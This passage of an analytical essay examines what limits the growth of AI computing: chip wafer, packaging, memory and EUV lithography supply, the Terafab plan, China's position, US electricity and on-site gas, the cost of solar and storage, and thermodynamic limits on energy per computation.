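Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI based its chip estimate on wafer production. It estimated leading-edge production in 2024 at 1.2 to 4 million wafers a year and assumed growth of 5–20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. About a fifth would go to data-centre processors. Packaging and memory would allow the output of these processors to grow by 30–100% a year, faster than wafer output, because wafers used for phones and PCs could go to AI chips instead. Epoch AI also allowed for better chips and for competition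 between companies. A single developer would hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips, use about 80% of them for training, and run each training job for two to nine months. In the median case, one run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

An audit can overestimate or underestimate the limit on computation. Using the lowest central estimate as the limit can overestimate it, because when several inputs are uncertain, their minimum is likely to be lower than that. For example, if two independent inputs each have an even chance of being sufficient, the chance that both are is only one in four. Taking supply plans as given can underestimate the limit, because people may respond to a shortage by using a substitute or paying for a new factory. Epoch AI deliberately took plans as given for power, assuming no expansion beyond what utilities and analysts had forecast.

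### The 2024 forecast against 2026 data

The packaging forecast has held up well. TSMC had announced growth of 60% a year through 2026. Packaging capacity grew by about 87% in 2025, near the top of the study's range, according to the year-end figures Epoch AI now uses. HBM grew faster than the forecasts of 45–60% a year Epoch AI cited. Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, although part of that rise may reflect higher prices.

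Total computing power is also ahead of the pace that the trend required. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million, so if its developer held a fifth of the world's chips, the total would have to reach about 100 million. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would happen in early 2028. In the study's median case, one developer devotes 100 million H100-equivalents to training. That would require a world total of 500–600 million, so the total would have to double every year until the end of 2030.

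Epoch AI also correctly identified the chip industry's bottlenecks. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could outbid phone makers for more logic wafers, but they couldn't get more packaging and memory until someone built more capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added packaging capacity, the designers' share of packaging fell to 80–85%, and memory became the bottleneck.

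The study's ranking of power ahead of chips as a constraint has held up less well so far. A report by the think tank CNAS (May 2026) quoted TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck was his company's wafers, not electricity. Logic chips are becoming scarce because chipmakers are running out of wafers to divert from other products. Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer, according to Patel, and its Rubin chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process that other AI chip designers also want.

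These constraints had not stopped growth by late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that chip constraints were significant but unlikely to prevent the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues.

### What the components cost

The cost of an AI chip clearly reflects the shortage of memory. Epoch AI estimated what the four designers spent on each component. Each range in brackets reflects uncertainty about that component's own cost.

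| Component | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Much of this comes from putting more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200. The circuits that perform floating-point operations make up only an eighth of component spending, so forecasts of the price of a FLOP depend largely on the price of memory.

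Buyers now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI chips, much more than the components cost. The difference pays for assembly, networking, research and, above all, profit.

### How a shortage becomes scarcity rent

In a shortage, buyers bid up the price until some of them drop out, and the increase is called scarcity rent. Patel estimated that the price of ordinary DRAM rose from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12, which adds roughly $100 to the cost of a phone with 12 gigabytes, more than makers of cheap phones can absorb. He projected that worldwide phone sales, which were once 1.4 billion a year, might fall to 800 million in 2026, freeing memory for AI companies willing to pay more. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

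The companies with the scarcest products have not always charged the most for them. In early 2026, according to Patel, Nvidia and the memory makers were earning high margins while TSMC held its prices steady. ASML had never raised the price of a machine by more than its performance had improved. That may be changing. Hsiao reported in July 2026 that ASML's executives saw room to raise prices, despite resistance from TSMC. ASML's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 54% in the second quarter to 57.5% in the third, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

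ASML could charge far more than it does for its EUV machines. About three and a half of them, costing about $1.2 billion in total, can pattern enough wafers each year for a gigawatt of AI chips. Patel puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion, so doubling the price of the machines would add about 2% to the cost of the first gigawatt, and less per gigawatt if the owner spread the price over many years of production.

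Whether such rents would persist in a much larger industry depends on how fast it grows. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents this with an adjustment cost, a premium that investors pay for expanding faster than suppliers can comfortably manage. It assumes that this cost rises with the fourth power of the pace of investment in computing, compared with the square for ordinary capital, so doubling an already rapid pace would multiply the cost by 16 instead of 4. The exponent is an assumption, with a range of 3 to 5, but the reasoning is sound. Suppliers could plan for a thousandfold expansion over forty years, which is growth of 19% a year. If it took only ten years, the industry would have to double every year, and buyers would probably pay a premium throughout as the shortage moved from one input to another.

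High prices eventually pay for new factories, and the profits from scarcity can then disappear entirely, as the memory makers' losses in 2023 show. Shortages also last longer because chipmakers remember such losses. CNAS notes that they hesitate to expand because fabs are expensive and slow to build, and because they have overbuilt before in response to inflated demand. ASML, by contrast, is a monopolist and can keep its margins high even when supply is ample, unless a competitor or a substitute for EUV emerges.

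### Longer projects and slower growth

The time it takes to obtain computing power depends on how much the buyer wants. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) noted that anyone can rent a processor within minutes, but a large enough order has to wait for new chip factories. Epoch AI quantified this relationship in 2025.

| What the buyer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
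|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The investment column gives the developer's total spending on computing when each step becomes necessary, so the last row doesn't mean that a fab costs $300 billion. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

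Epoch AI argues that growth must slow partly because nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn. Investors therefore prefer to expand in stages of perhaps tenfold and see the returns from one stage before paying for the next. As projects take longer, investors wait longer for those returns, and the delays add up. OpenAI's computing stock was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

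Lead times get longer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be half as large as its estimate. The assumption that investors wait for results has also weakened since 2025, because companies are committing to later stages before they have seen the returns from earlier ones. Evertiq reports that some of ASML's customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030, and Patel says Nvidia has signed $90 billion of long-term supply contracts.

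Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has weakened since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Patel expected OpenAI's capacity to grow from about two gigawatts at the end of 2025 to ten at the end of 2027, or 2.2-fold a year, with no slowdown. The argument that lead times will slow growth is more persuasive for the 2030s, when a tenfold expansion would require many new fabs and the machines to fill them.

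### The rising cost of a factory

A new chip factory may cost tens of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2026). The latest extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines cost up to $400 million each, while earlier ones sold for about $150 million. Lithography now makes up about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic wafer, up from 17% around 2014.

According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, TSMC's capital spending grew by 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew by 8%. At those rates, capital spending per additional wafer of capacity rose by about 6.5% a year, or roughly three-quarters over the period. Computation still became cheaper because each wafer came to hold many more transistors.

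If transistors stopped shrinking, wafers would have to become cheaper through standard designs and mass production of the machines. The study assumed that if TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year, capacity would grow by 27%. This assumption applies a ratio from a period of slow growth to a pace the industry has never sustained.

### Lithography as the final limit

Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029 EUV machines will limit the supply of AI chips, whatever happens to power, memory or packaging. His calculation has few steps:

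1. The wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips need about 2 million EUV exposures, including those for memory.
2. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 exposures a year.
3. A gigawatt of new chips each year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
4. Customers already have 250–300 machines. With yearly output rising from 70 to just over 100, they would have about 700 by the end of 2030.
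5. If AI used all of them, they could supply about 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

Producing 200 gigawatts of chips a year would be ten times the industry's current output of roughly 20 gigawatts a year, according to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (2026). If chips last five years, that rate would sustain a total of one terawatt.

Two of the inputs to Patel's forecast have changed since March. ASML's plans would take its output past 100 machines a year in 2028, two years earlier than he assumed. If output kept growing by 30% a year until 2030, customers would have about 860 machines, enough for almost 250 gigawatts a year. But demand has also risen. In October 2026 ASML announced that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028. The shortage may therefore arrive sooner than Patel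 expected, and at a higher level of output.

Patel acknowledges that his figure also leaves out improvements to the machines. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and doubling the machines' speed would double the ceiling. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes the start of Intel's volume production with High NA EUV, a more precise type of machine that ASML counts separately. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically around the end of the decade, which would yield many more bits per exposure.

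Chipmakers could also return to older 7-nanometre processes, which don't require EUV. Patel doubts that this would help much, because large AI models run across many chips and lose speed when data moves between them. He points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can outperform its older Hopper chips by a factor of about 20 on some models. But both generations use nearly the same manufacturing process, so the example also shows how much design can improve performance without smaller transistors. Chips from older fabs would use more power and cost more, but some buyers might accept that in a severe shortage.

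Lithography could thus plausibly limit growth around 2030, but it is a poor guide to the limit at very large scales. A petawatt of computing, with chips replaced every five years, would need about 700,000 of today's lithography machines, a thousand times the stock Patel expects in 2030. At 30% growth a year, the stock would take 26 years to reach that size. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that energy on Earth would allow chip production to grow about 100,000-fold, so the supply of machines would affect when such a build-out happened more than how large it became.

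### Terafab

The most ambitious plan to expand chip production is Terafab, a joint project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX in Texas. It would make logic and memory chips and package them on one site, eventually producing one terawatt of computing a year. Fortune (2026) reported that when Musk presented the plan in March 2026, he spoke of 100–200 gigawatts a year for use on Earth and a terawatt for space, but gave no timeline. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted the state's governor as saying that the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs.

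The budget is far too small for the goal. By Patel's figures, making a terawatt of chips a year would take about 3,500 EUV machines, which is 32 times as many as ASML plans to make in 2028 and would cost over $1 trillion. The first phase's whole budget would buy fewer than fifty, even if none of it were spent on a building. Musk has also spoken of a fab that processes a million wafers a month, which would be larger than any in existence. If it divided them between logic and memory in the proportions Rubin requires, its yearly output of chips would draw about 52 gigawatts, a twentieth of a terawatt. To reach a terawatt with the same number of wafers, the chips would have to draw about twenty times as much power per wafer.

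Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room within a year or two. He is much less confident about the manufacturing process, which TSMC, Intel and Samsung have each refined over decades. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) notes that Musk has no background in chip production and a history of over-promising on schedules. Terafab could still add useful capacity, but it would compete with TSMC for the same scarce machines, so for several years it might do more to redistribute those machines than to increase the world's chip output.

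### Skilled workers

Extra spending increases the supply of trained engineers even more slowly than the supply of machines. The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) suggested that a lack of workers might become the AI industry's biggest obstacle. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt applied the bottleneck approach to manufacturing over a ten-year period and found that the supply of skilled workers imposed the tightest limits. They concluded that chip production is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ cumulative FLOP by 2034, which makes some scenarios for early transformative AI less likely, but they considered a large expansion from present levels plausible.

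Their limit leaves an enormous amount of room. Running at full speed all year, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would perform about 10³⁰ FLOP, a millionth of that total. If capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2034, the cumulative total would be about 4 × 10³³, less than a hundredth of it. Energy would also run short long before then. At today's 10¹² FLOP/J, performing 10³⁶ operations would take as much energy as humanity now uses in 1,600 years, and chips a hundred times more efficient would still need 16 years' worth. The result is useful for ruling out the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't establish that a shortage of workers would hold back growth at anything like the present rate. (If machines could do the work, the limit would change altogether.)

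### China's power and its chips

China has plenty of electricity and too few chips, so it is a good test of which input is scarcer. Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines, and since December 2024 American rules have also cut off most of their supply of foreign HBM. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, depends on 5–7-nanometre-class processes.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It gets only about 40% as much computation from each watt as Colossus 2. Abundant power makes this inefficiency tolerable but does not relieve the shortage of chips. Each H100-equivalent cost about $79,000, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle, based on Epoch AI's figures for that site.

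Huawei's memory shortage will ease by 2028, but its processors will fall further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory will widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Combined, these give Nvidia roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory in 2028 by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, because its processors would be too weak.

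China's prospects are better over a longer horizon. Patel expects that by 2030 it will make its own older-type lithography machines and have a small number of working EUV machines. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production. If China takes as long, it could begin producing leading-edge chips in large numbers in the second half of the 2030s, and its surplus of electricity would then be an advantage.

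## Electricity supply on Earth

American developers can buy chips but often cannot get the electricity to run them on time, while Chinese developers have the opposite problem. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the most acute limit on American computing. Electricity makes up only 6% of the cost of a data centre, so its price matters little to an owner, but the date it arrives matters a great deal.

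### The cost of a late connection

In the one-gigawatt example, doubling the price of electricity from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour raises the total cost by only 6%, while a year's wait for a grid connection costs the owner $5.1 billion of the chips' working life. Dividing that loss by the electricity the site uses gives the premium worth paying to avoid it:

**highest worthwhile premium per MWh = value of the time saved ÷ electricity used over the hardware's life**

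Over five years the site uses about 44 million megawatt-hours, so avoiding a year's delay is worth $116 per megawatt-hour. The owner would break even paying $166 per megawatt-hour, more than three times the normal price of $50.

Lost sales can make the delay much more expensive. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. At $12 billion, the premium worth paying rises to $274 per megawatt-hour. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that by August 2026, large clusters available at short notice rented for up to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, and that a leading AI lab could earn over $100 billion by selling its models' output from one gigawatt.

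The higher figures are less reliable. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to this industry, and the $100 billion comes from a simulation that assumes a company sells everything it produces at current prices. The figures also count revenue rather than profit, and a delayed site still earns money once it opens. A developer who hears of the delay early enough can postpone the chip order and lose less than $5.1 billion. But even a fraction of that loss would justify an expensive private power plant.

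### From a request to a running site

A new site needs a power plant somewhere, equipment to carry the power, and permission to build and connect both. The waiting times below come from Epoch AI, Pandey and colleagues, and Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*.

| Step | Typical wait in the United States | How developers shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission line | about 10 years | Build close to a power plant |
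| Grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years | Put the plant on the data centre's own site |
| Large gas plant | 4–6 years | Use smaller turbines or engines |
| Large turbine or its transformer | 3–4 years, once about 18 months | Reserve early or buy second-hand |
| Small on-site turbines | 1–3 years | Rent truck-mounted units |
| On-site gas engines | 15–24 months | Rent |
| Air-quality permit for on-site gas | a year or more in many places | Choose another state |

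Much of the queue consists of projects that nobody will build. Utilities have to study whether each large new load would destabilise the network, and developers file the same project with several utilities to see which answers first. In the area served by AEP Ohio, developers had requested 35 gigawatts by mid-2024, but had no control of any land for 68% of it. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that requests for large connections are nine times the demand it forecasts from data centres in 2030. Duplicate requests slow the studies, which encourages developers to file more. Utilities now often ask for large deposits, which should discourage some of these requests.

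The shortage of generation is more serious. Grid operators count only firm capacity, the constant demand a power plant lets them serve without more blackouts. In its auction for 2027–28, PJM, the largest American grid operator, secured 6.5 gigawatts less than its reliability target required. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that spare firm capacity across the country will run out by 2027, because the industry adds only about 15 gigawatts a year. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year but much less firm capacity, because solar farms all stop at sunset and a four-hour battery cannot cover a six-hour shortage.

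Gas turbines could fill the gap if their makers were willing to expand faster. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, but the market then collapsed, and between 2017 and 2022 its yearly output fell below 10 gigawatts. It now plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year without enlarging its factories, while Siemens Energy plans to grow from about 20 gigawatts to more than 30. Only four Western companies make the blades, which have to survive extreme heat, and they would lose the most if the boom ended. Like the memory makers, these companies have good reason to be cautious, even though turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

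Existing power plants could also serve more data centres if the data centres used less power when demand peaks. Utilities build for a few hours of peak demand a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of 22 hours at full power. In the one-gigawatt example, losing 22 hours of work costs about $19 million a year, a tiny fraction of what a year's delay would cost. The technical problems are a bigger obstacle than the cost, and nobody has yet done this on a large scale. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that such flexibility, together with easier rules for backup and on-site generators, could provide between 11 and 106 gigawatts.

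### Leaving the grid

Many developers now build gas plants beside their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection. Small turbines and engines cost $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, cost $3,000–4,000 but take only weeks to install. A private plant has no grid to fall back on, so it needs spare capacity, which the IEA puts at 30–70% of demand. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the plant for a one-gigawatt site would cost $2.6–3.4 billion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that running a gas plant costs about $45 per megawatt-hour, close to the grid price in the example, so most of the extra expense is the plant itself. The plant pays for itself if it brings the site into service six to eight months sooner.

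Some buyers also accept less reliable power than they used to. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, but many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for 99% and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Accepting lower reliability makes a private power plant cheaper because it needs less spare capacity.

Forecasters disagree about how much data centres will rely on on-site power. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, but doubts that it is a faster way to get power at scale because turbines are in short supply. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), shows 47 gigawatts of American projects in the pipeline, but developers have broken ground on only about a fifth of the projects the agency tracks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half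 of new American data centres from 2028, and equipment sales to exceed 50 gigawatts a year by 2029.

Events since then support the higher forecast, at least in direction. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft alone signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power during 2026, a fifth of the IEA's upper figure for the whole world. SpaceX's plant at Southaven, Mississippi, grew from about 495 megawatts in February to more than 1,200 in July. But contracts can still fall through, and 50 gigawatts a year would require far more equipment than any of these projects.

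Building permits may be harder to get than equipment. xAI put its plant in Mississippi because Tennessee could not grant a permit in time. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near the company's first site after it installed turbines. In PJM's region, permitting caused more changes to power-plant schedules than supply chains did. Local opposition had blocked or delayed American data-centre projects worth $98 billion by mid-2025, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites.

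Most of these obstacles only delay construction. New factories can end the shortage of turbines and transformers within several years, and developers can avoid the ten-year wait for a transmission line by moving to the power source. Local opposition can permanently block a site, but it does not limit the national total as long as other communities accept projects. Gas supply is a more lasting limit. Epoch AI found at least one analysis in which American drillers could supply enough gas for another 100 gigawatts of power plants, though the head of the utility NextEra thought pipelines would be an obstacle. Nobody has made a similar case for supplying a terawatt of plants.

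### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts of AI's power demand can look contradictory because they measure different things.

| Forecast | What it measures | Value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One training run on a single American campus | 1–5 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One training run spread across the United States | 2–45 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | One training run, wherever it takes place | 4–16 GW |
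| Epoch AI and EPRI | All AI data centres worldwide, peak capacity | more than 100 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres worldwide, average use | 108 GW |

Epoch AI based its range of 2–45 gigawatts on projected electricity supply to data centres. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary cloud services would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of it to one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. The range is wide because each of these inputs is uncertain.

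Such a run would have to be spread across many sites. Each site processes its share of a batch of data, then exchanges updates with the others before the next batch begins. Epoch AI calculated that this exchange would take signals 0.11 seconds even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, which would allow 240 million updates in 300 days. It also judged that developers could install enough fibre to carry the data, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

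Epoch AI later worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, to forecast demand for power instead. The computation used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, but power grows more slowly because chips become more efficient and runs last longer. If efficiency improves by 40% a year and runs lengthen by 15%, a 4.5-fold increase in computation requires 2.8 times as much power. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that power would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 4–16 gigawatts in 2030. They did not model whether suppliers could deliver it.

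Official estimates of the power needed for the largest runs of 2030 also rose, from 1–5 gigawatts in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) to 4–16 gigawatts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Both reports concluded that energy would probably not prevent AI computing from growing at its current rate through the end of the decade.

The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, up from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Epoch AI's figure is more than 100 gigawatts for AI alone, but part of the difference arises because that figure is peak capacity and the IEA's is average use. The IEA expects use by AI data centres to triple and use by conventional ones to grow by 40%, which, given its totals, implies that AI data centres will draw about 58 gigawatts on average in 2030. If they run at 71% of capacity, their total capacity would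 be about 80 gigawatts.

So far, the supply-based forecast has been too low. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implied that American AI capacity would grow by 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 8 by mid-2026. By then, AI computing worldwide was using roughly 30 gigawatts. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI and EPRI assume, the American total was nearly twice the forecast. Developers found more power than utilities had planned for, partly by generating their own and partly by taking a larger share of the available supply.

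The range of 4–16 gigawatts still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found in September 2026 that the record for power in a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November the largest operating site, New Carlisle, had just over one gigawatt. The record would have to double about every two years to reach 4 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and every year to reach 16. The largest site planned for 2028 has less than 2.3 gigawatts, so a run near the top of the range would probably need several sites. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, five times as much as a year earlier, although Musk's companies often miss such dates.

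The IEA has raised its projection of data-centre electricity use in 2030 only slightly, from 945 terawatt-hours in its 2025 report to 950 in its latest one. Data-centre use grew by 17% in 2025, as the IEA had expected, but investment has risen much faster. The IEA says the revision is small because energy equipment and chips are both in short supply, and it sees more room for growth after 2030.

### A hundred gigawatts and a terawatt

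The IEA estimates that 950 terawatt-hours will be about 3% of the world's electricity demand in 2030, which implies that world demand will average 3.6 terawatts. A continuous supply of a hundred gigawatts would be just under 3% of that, and about a fifth of what American power plants now produce. A terawatt would be 28% of world demand and twice American production.

Gas could supply the first 100 gigawatts, but supplying a terawatt would be difficult. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to produce about 54 gigawatts of turbines a year. With 30% spare capacity, supplying 100 gigawatts would require their entire output for two and a half years, and supplying a terawatt would require it for 24 years. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that supplying much more than 100 gigawatts would require an unprecedented effort.

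Solar panel production is much closer to the necessary scale. Forethought estimates that a site running only on solar power and batteries needs 4.6 kilowatts of panels for each kilowatt of continuous supply, because of night, bad weather and losses. A terawatt of computing would therefore need 4.6 terawatts of panels. The world installed roughly 0.6 terawatts in 2024, so at that rate, making enough panels would take about eight years if nobody else bought any.

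The land needed depends on the output of the panels and the space between them. At a sunny site, a square metre of panel rated at 200 watts produces 56 watts on average. Panels cover perhaps a third of the ground because rows need space between them, so the average is about 19 watts per square metre of land. The surplus needed for continuous supply lowers this to about 14 watts.

| Continuous supply | Land for solar power | Comparison |
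|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | 7,000 km² | slightly larger than Delaware |
| 1 terawatt | 70,000 km² | the Republic of Ireland |
| 1 petawatt | 70 million km² | nearly half of the Earth's land |

Forethought estimates that solar farms supplying 100 gigawatts would cover 5,000–10,000 square kilometres. Land is therefore not a serious limit at a terawatt, though it becomes one at a petawatt. Even at a terawatt, computing would have to move. Kauf notes that American developers are building 19 of their 21 new large AI data centres within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and a solar farm the size of Ireland would have to be in a desert.

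### The long-run price of solar power

Storage costs more than the solar panels if a site has to run through long spells of bad weather. Forethought's design for a site with no gas backup costs $20,300 per kilowatt of continuous power, including $14,000 for 80 hours of batteries. Forethought spreads the full cost over five years, which gives $463 per megawatt-hour. That figure is too high for a long-run price because panels last far longer than chips. If investors earn 7% a year, panels last 25 years and batteries last 15, the same design costs about $237 per megawatt-hour before upkeep.

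A cheaper design has 16 hours of batteries, enough for most nights, and shuts down in bad weather. Its electricity costs about $97 per megawatt-hour. For a one-gigawatt site, the extra 64 hours of storage would cost $1.2 billion a year, about as much as leaving the computers idle 17% of the time, so most owners would prefer to shut down occasionally. Adding a gas turbine that runs 10% of the time is better still. With the same lifetimes and returns, electricity from Forethought's solar design with gas backup costs about $61 per megawatt-hour, not much more than the grid price in the example.

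Wright's law gives a rough idea of how far these prices could fall. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and lithium-ion batteries have become cheaper at a similar rate. The table applies that rate to solar farms and batteries and keeps the remaining costs fixed at about $12 per megawatt-hour.

| Doublings of cumulative production | 16 hours of storage | 80 hours of storage |
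|---|---|---|
| None | $97 per MWh | $237 per MWh |
| 2 | $66 | $156 |
| 4 | $47 | $104 |
| 6 | $34 | $71 |
| 10 | $21 | $36 |

The world already has about 3 terawatts of solar panels, so adding enough for a terawatt of computing would take 1.3 doublings. Batteries would probably need more doublings, because the 16 to 80 terawatt-hours needed exceeds everything the industry has made so far. The row for two doublings, $66–156 per megawatt-hour, is therefore a fair guide to the cost of electricity for a terawatt of computing powered by sunlight alone. At today's hardware prices, even the upper figure would raise the cost of computing by only about 12%.

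These prices may be too low. Panels make up well under half the cost of a solar farm, and the frames, wiring and labour get cheaper more slowly. If the cost of the whole system fell by only 10% per doubling, the cheaper design would cost $68 after four doublings instead of $47. The calculation also assumes that there are enough minerals for the extra production.

Solar production would have to double between ten and eleven times to reach a petawatt. At $21–36 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $180–320 trillion a year, 1.5 to 2.5 times the world's current economic output.

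## How much computation a joule can buy

The amount of computation a given supply of electricity provides depends on how many operations a chip performs per joule. Modern processors perform roughly a quadrillion times as many operations per joule as ENIAC did in 1946, according to *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Efficiency doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. The best-known physical limit on efficiency is the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit, but today's kind of chip will reach other limits long before that one.

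### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset reduces the cell's possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they do this by absorbing heat:

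**minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2**

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) calculates that erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (27°C) takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

A joule can power fewer FLOP than bit erasures, because one FLOP erases many bits. Chips do arithmetic with logic gates, and most gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has 16 AND gates and 12 adders. If each of these 28 parts erased one bit, a joule could power at most 1.2 × 10¹⁹ four-bit multiplications. Multiplying longer numbers takes many more gates.

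Counting only the bits in a computation's output, and not those erased along the way, makes the room for improvement look far too large. Litowitz and colleagues compare the energy an AI model uses to produce one token (a short piece of text), about 1.8 joules, with the minimum energy needed to erase the 12 or so bits they assign to a token. The ratio is 5 × 10¹⁹, and they conclude that enormous efficiency gains are possible. But they also note that a token takes about 10¹² FLOP. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, the minimum for a token would be about 3 microjoules, and the ratio would shrink to about 600,000.

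Real gates also need a margin above the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would often flip a bit stored with so little energy. According to Litowitz and colleagues, today's gates use 10³ to 10⁶ times that energy each time they switch. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

### A limit for CMOS chips

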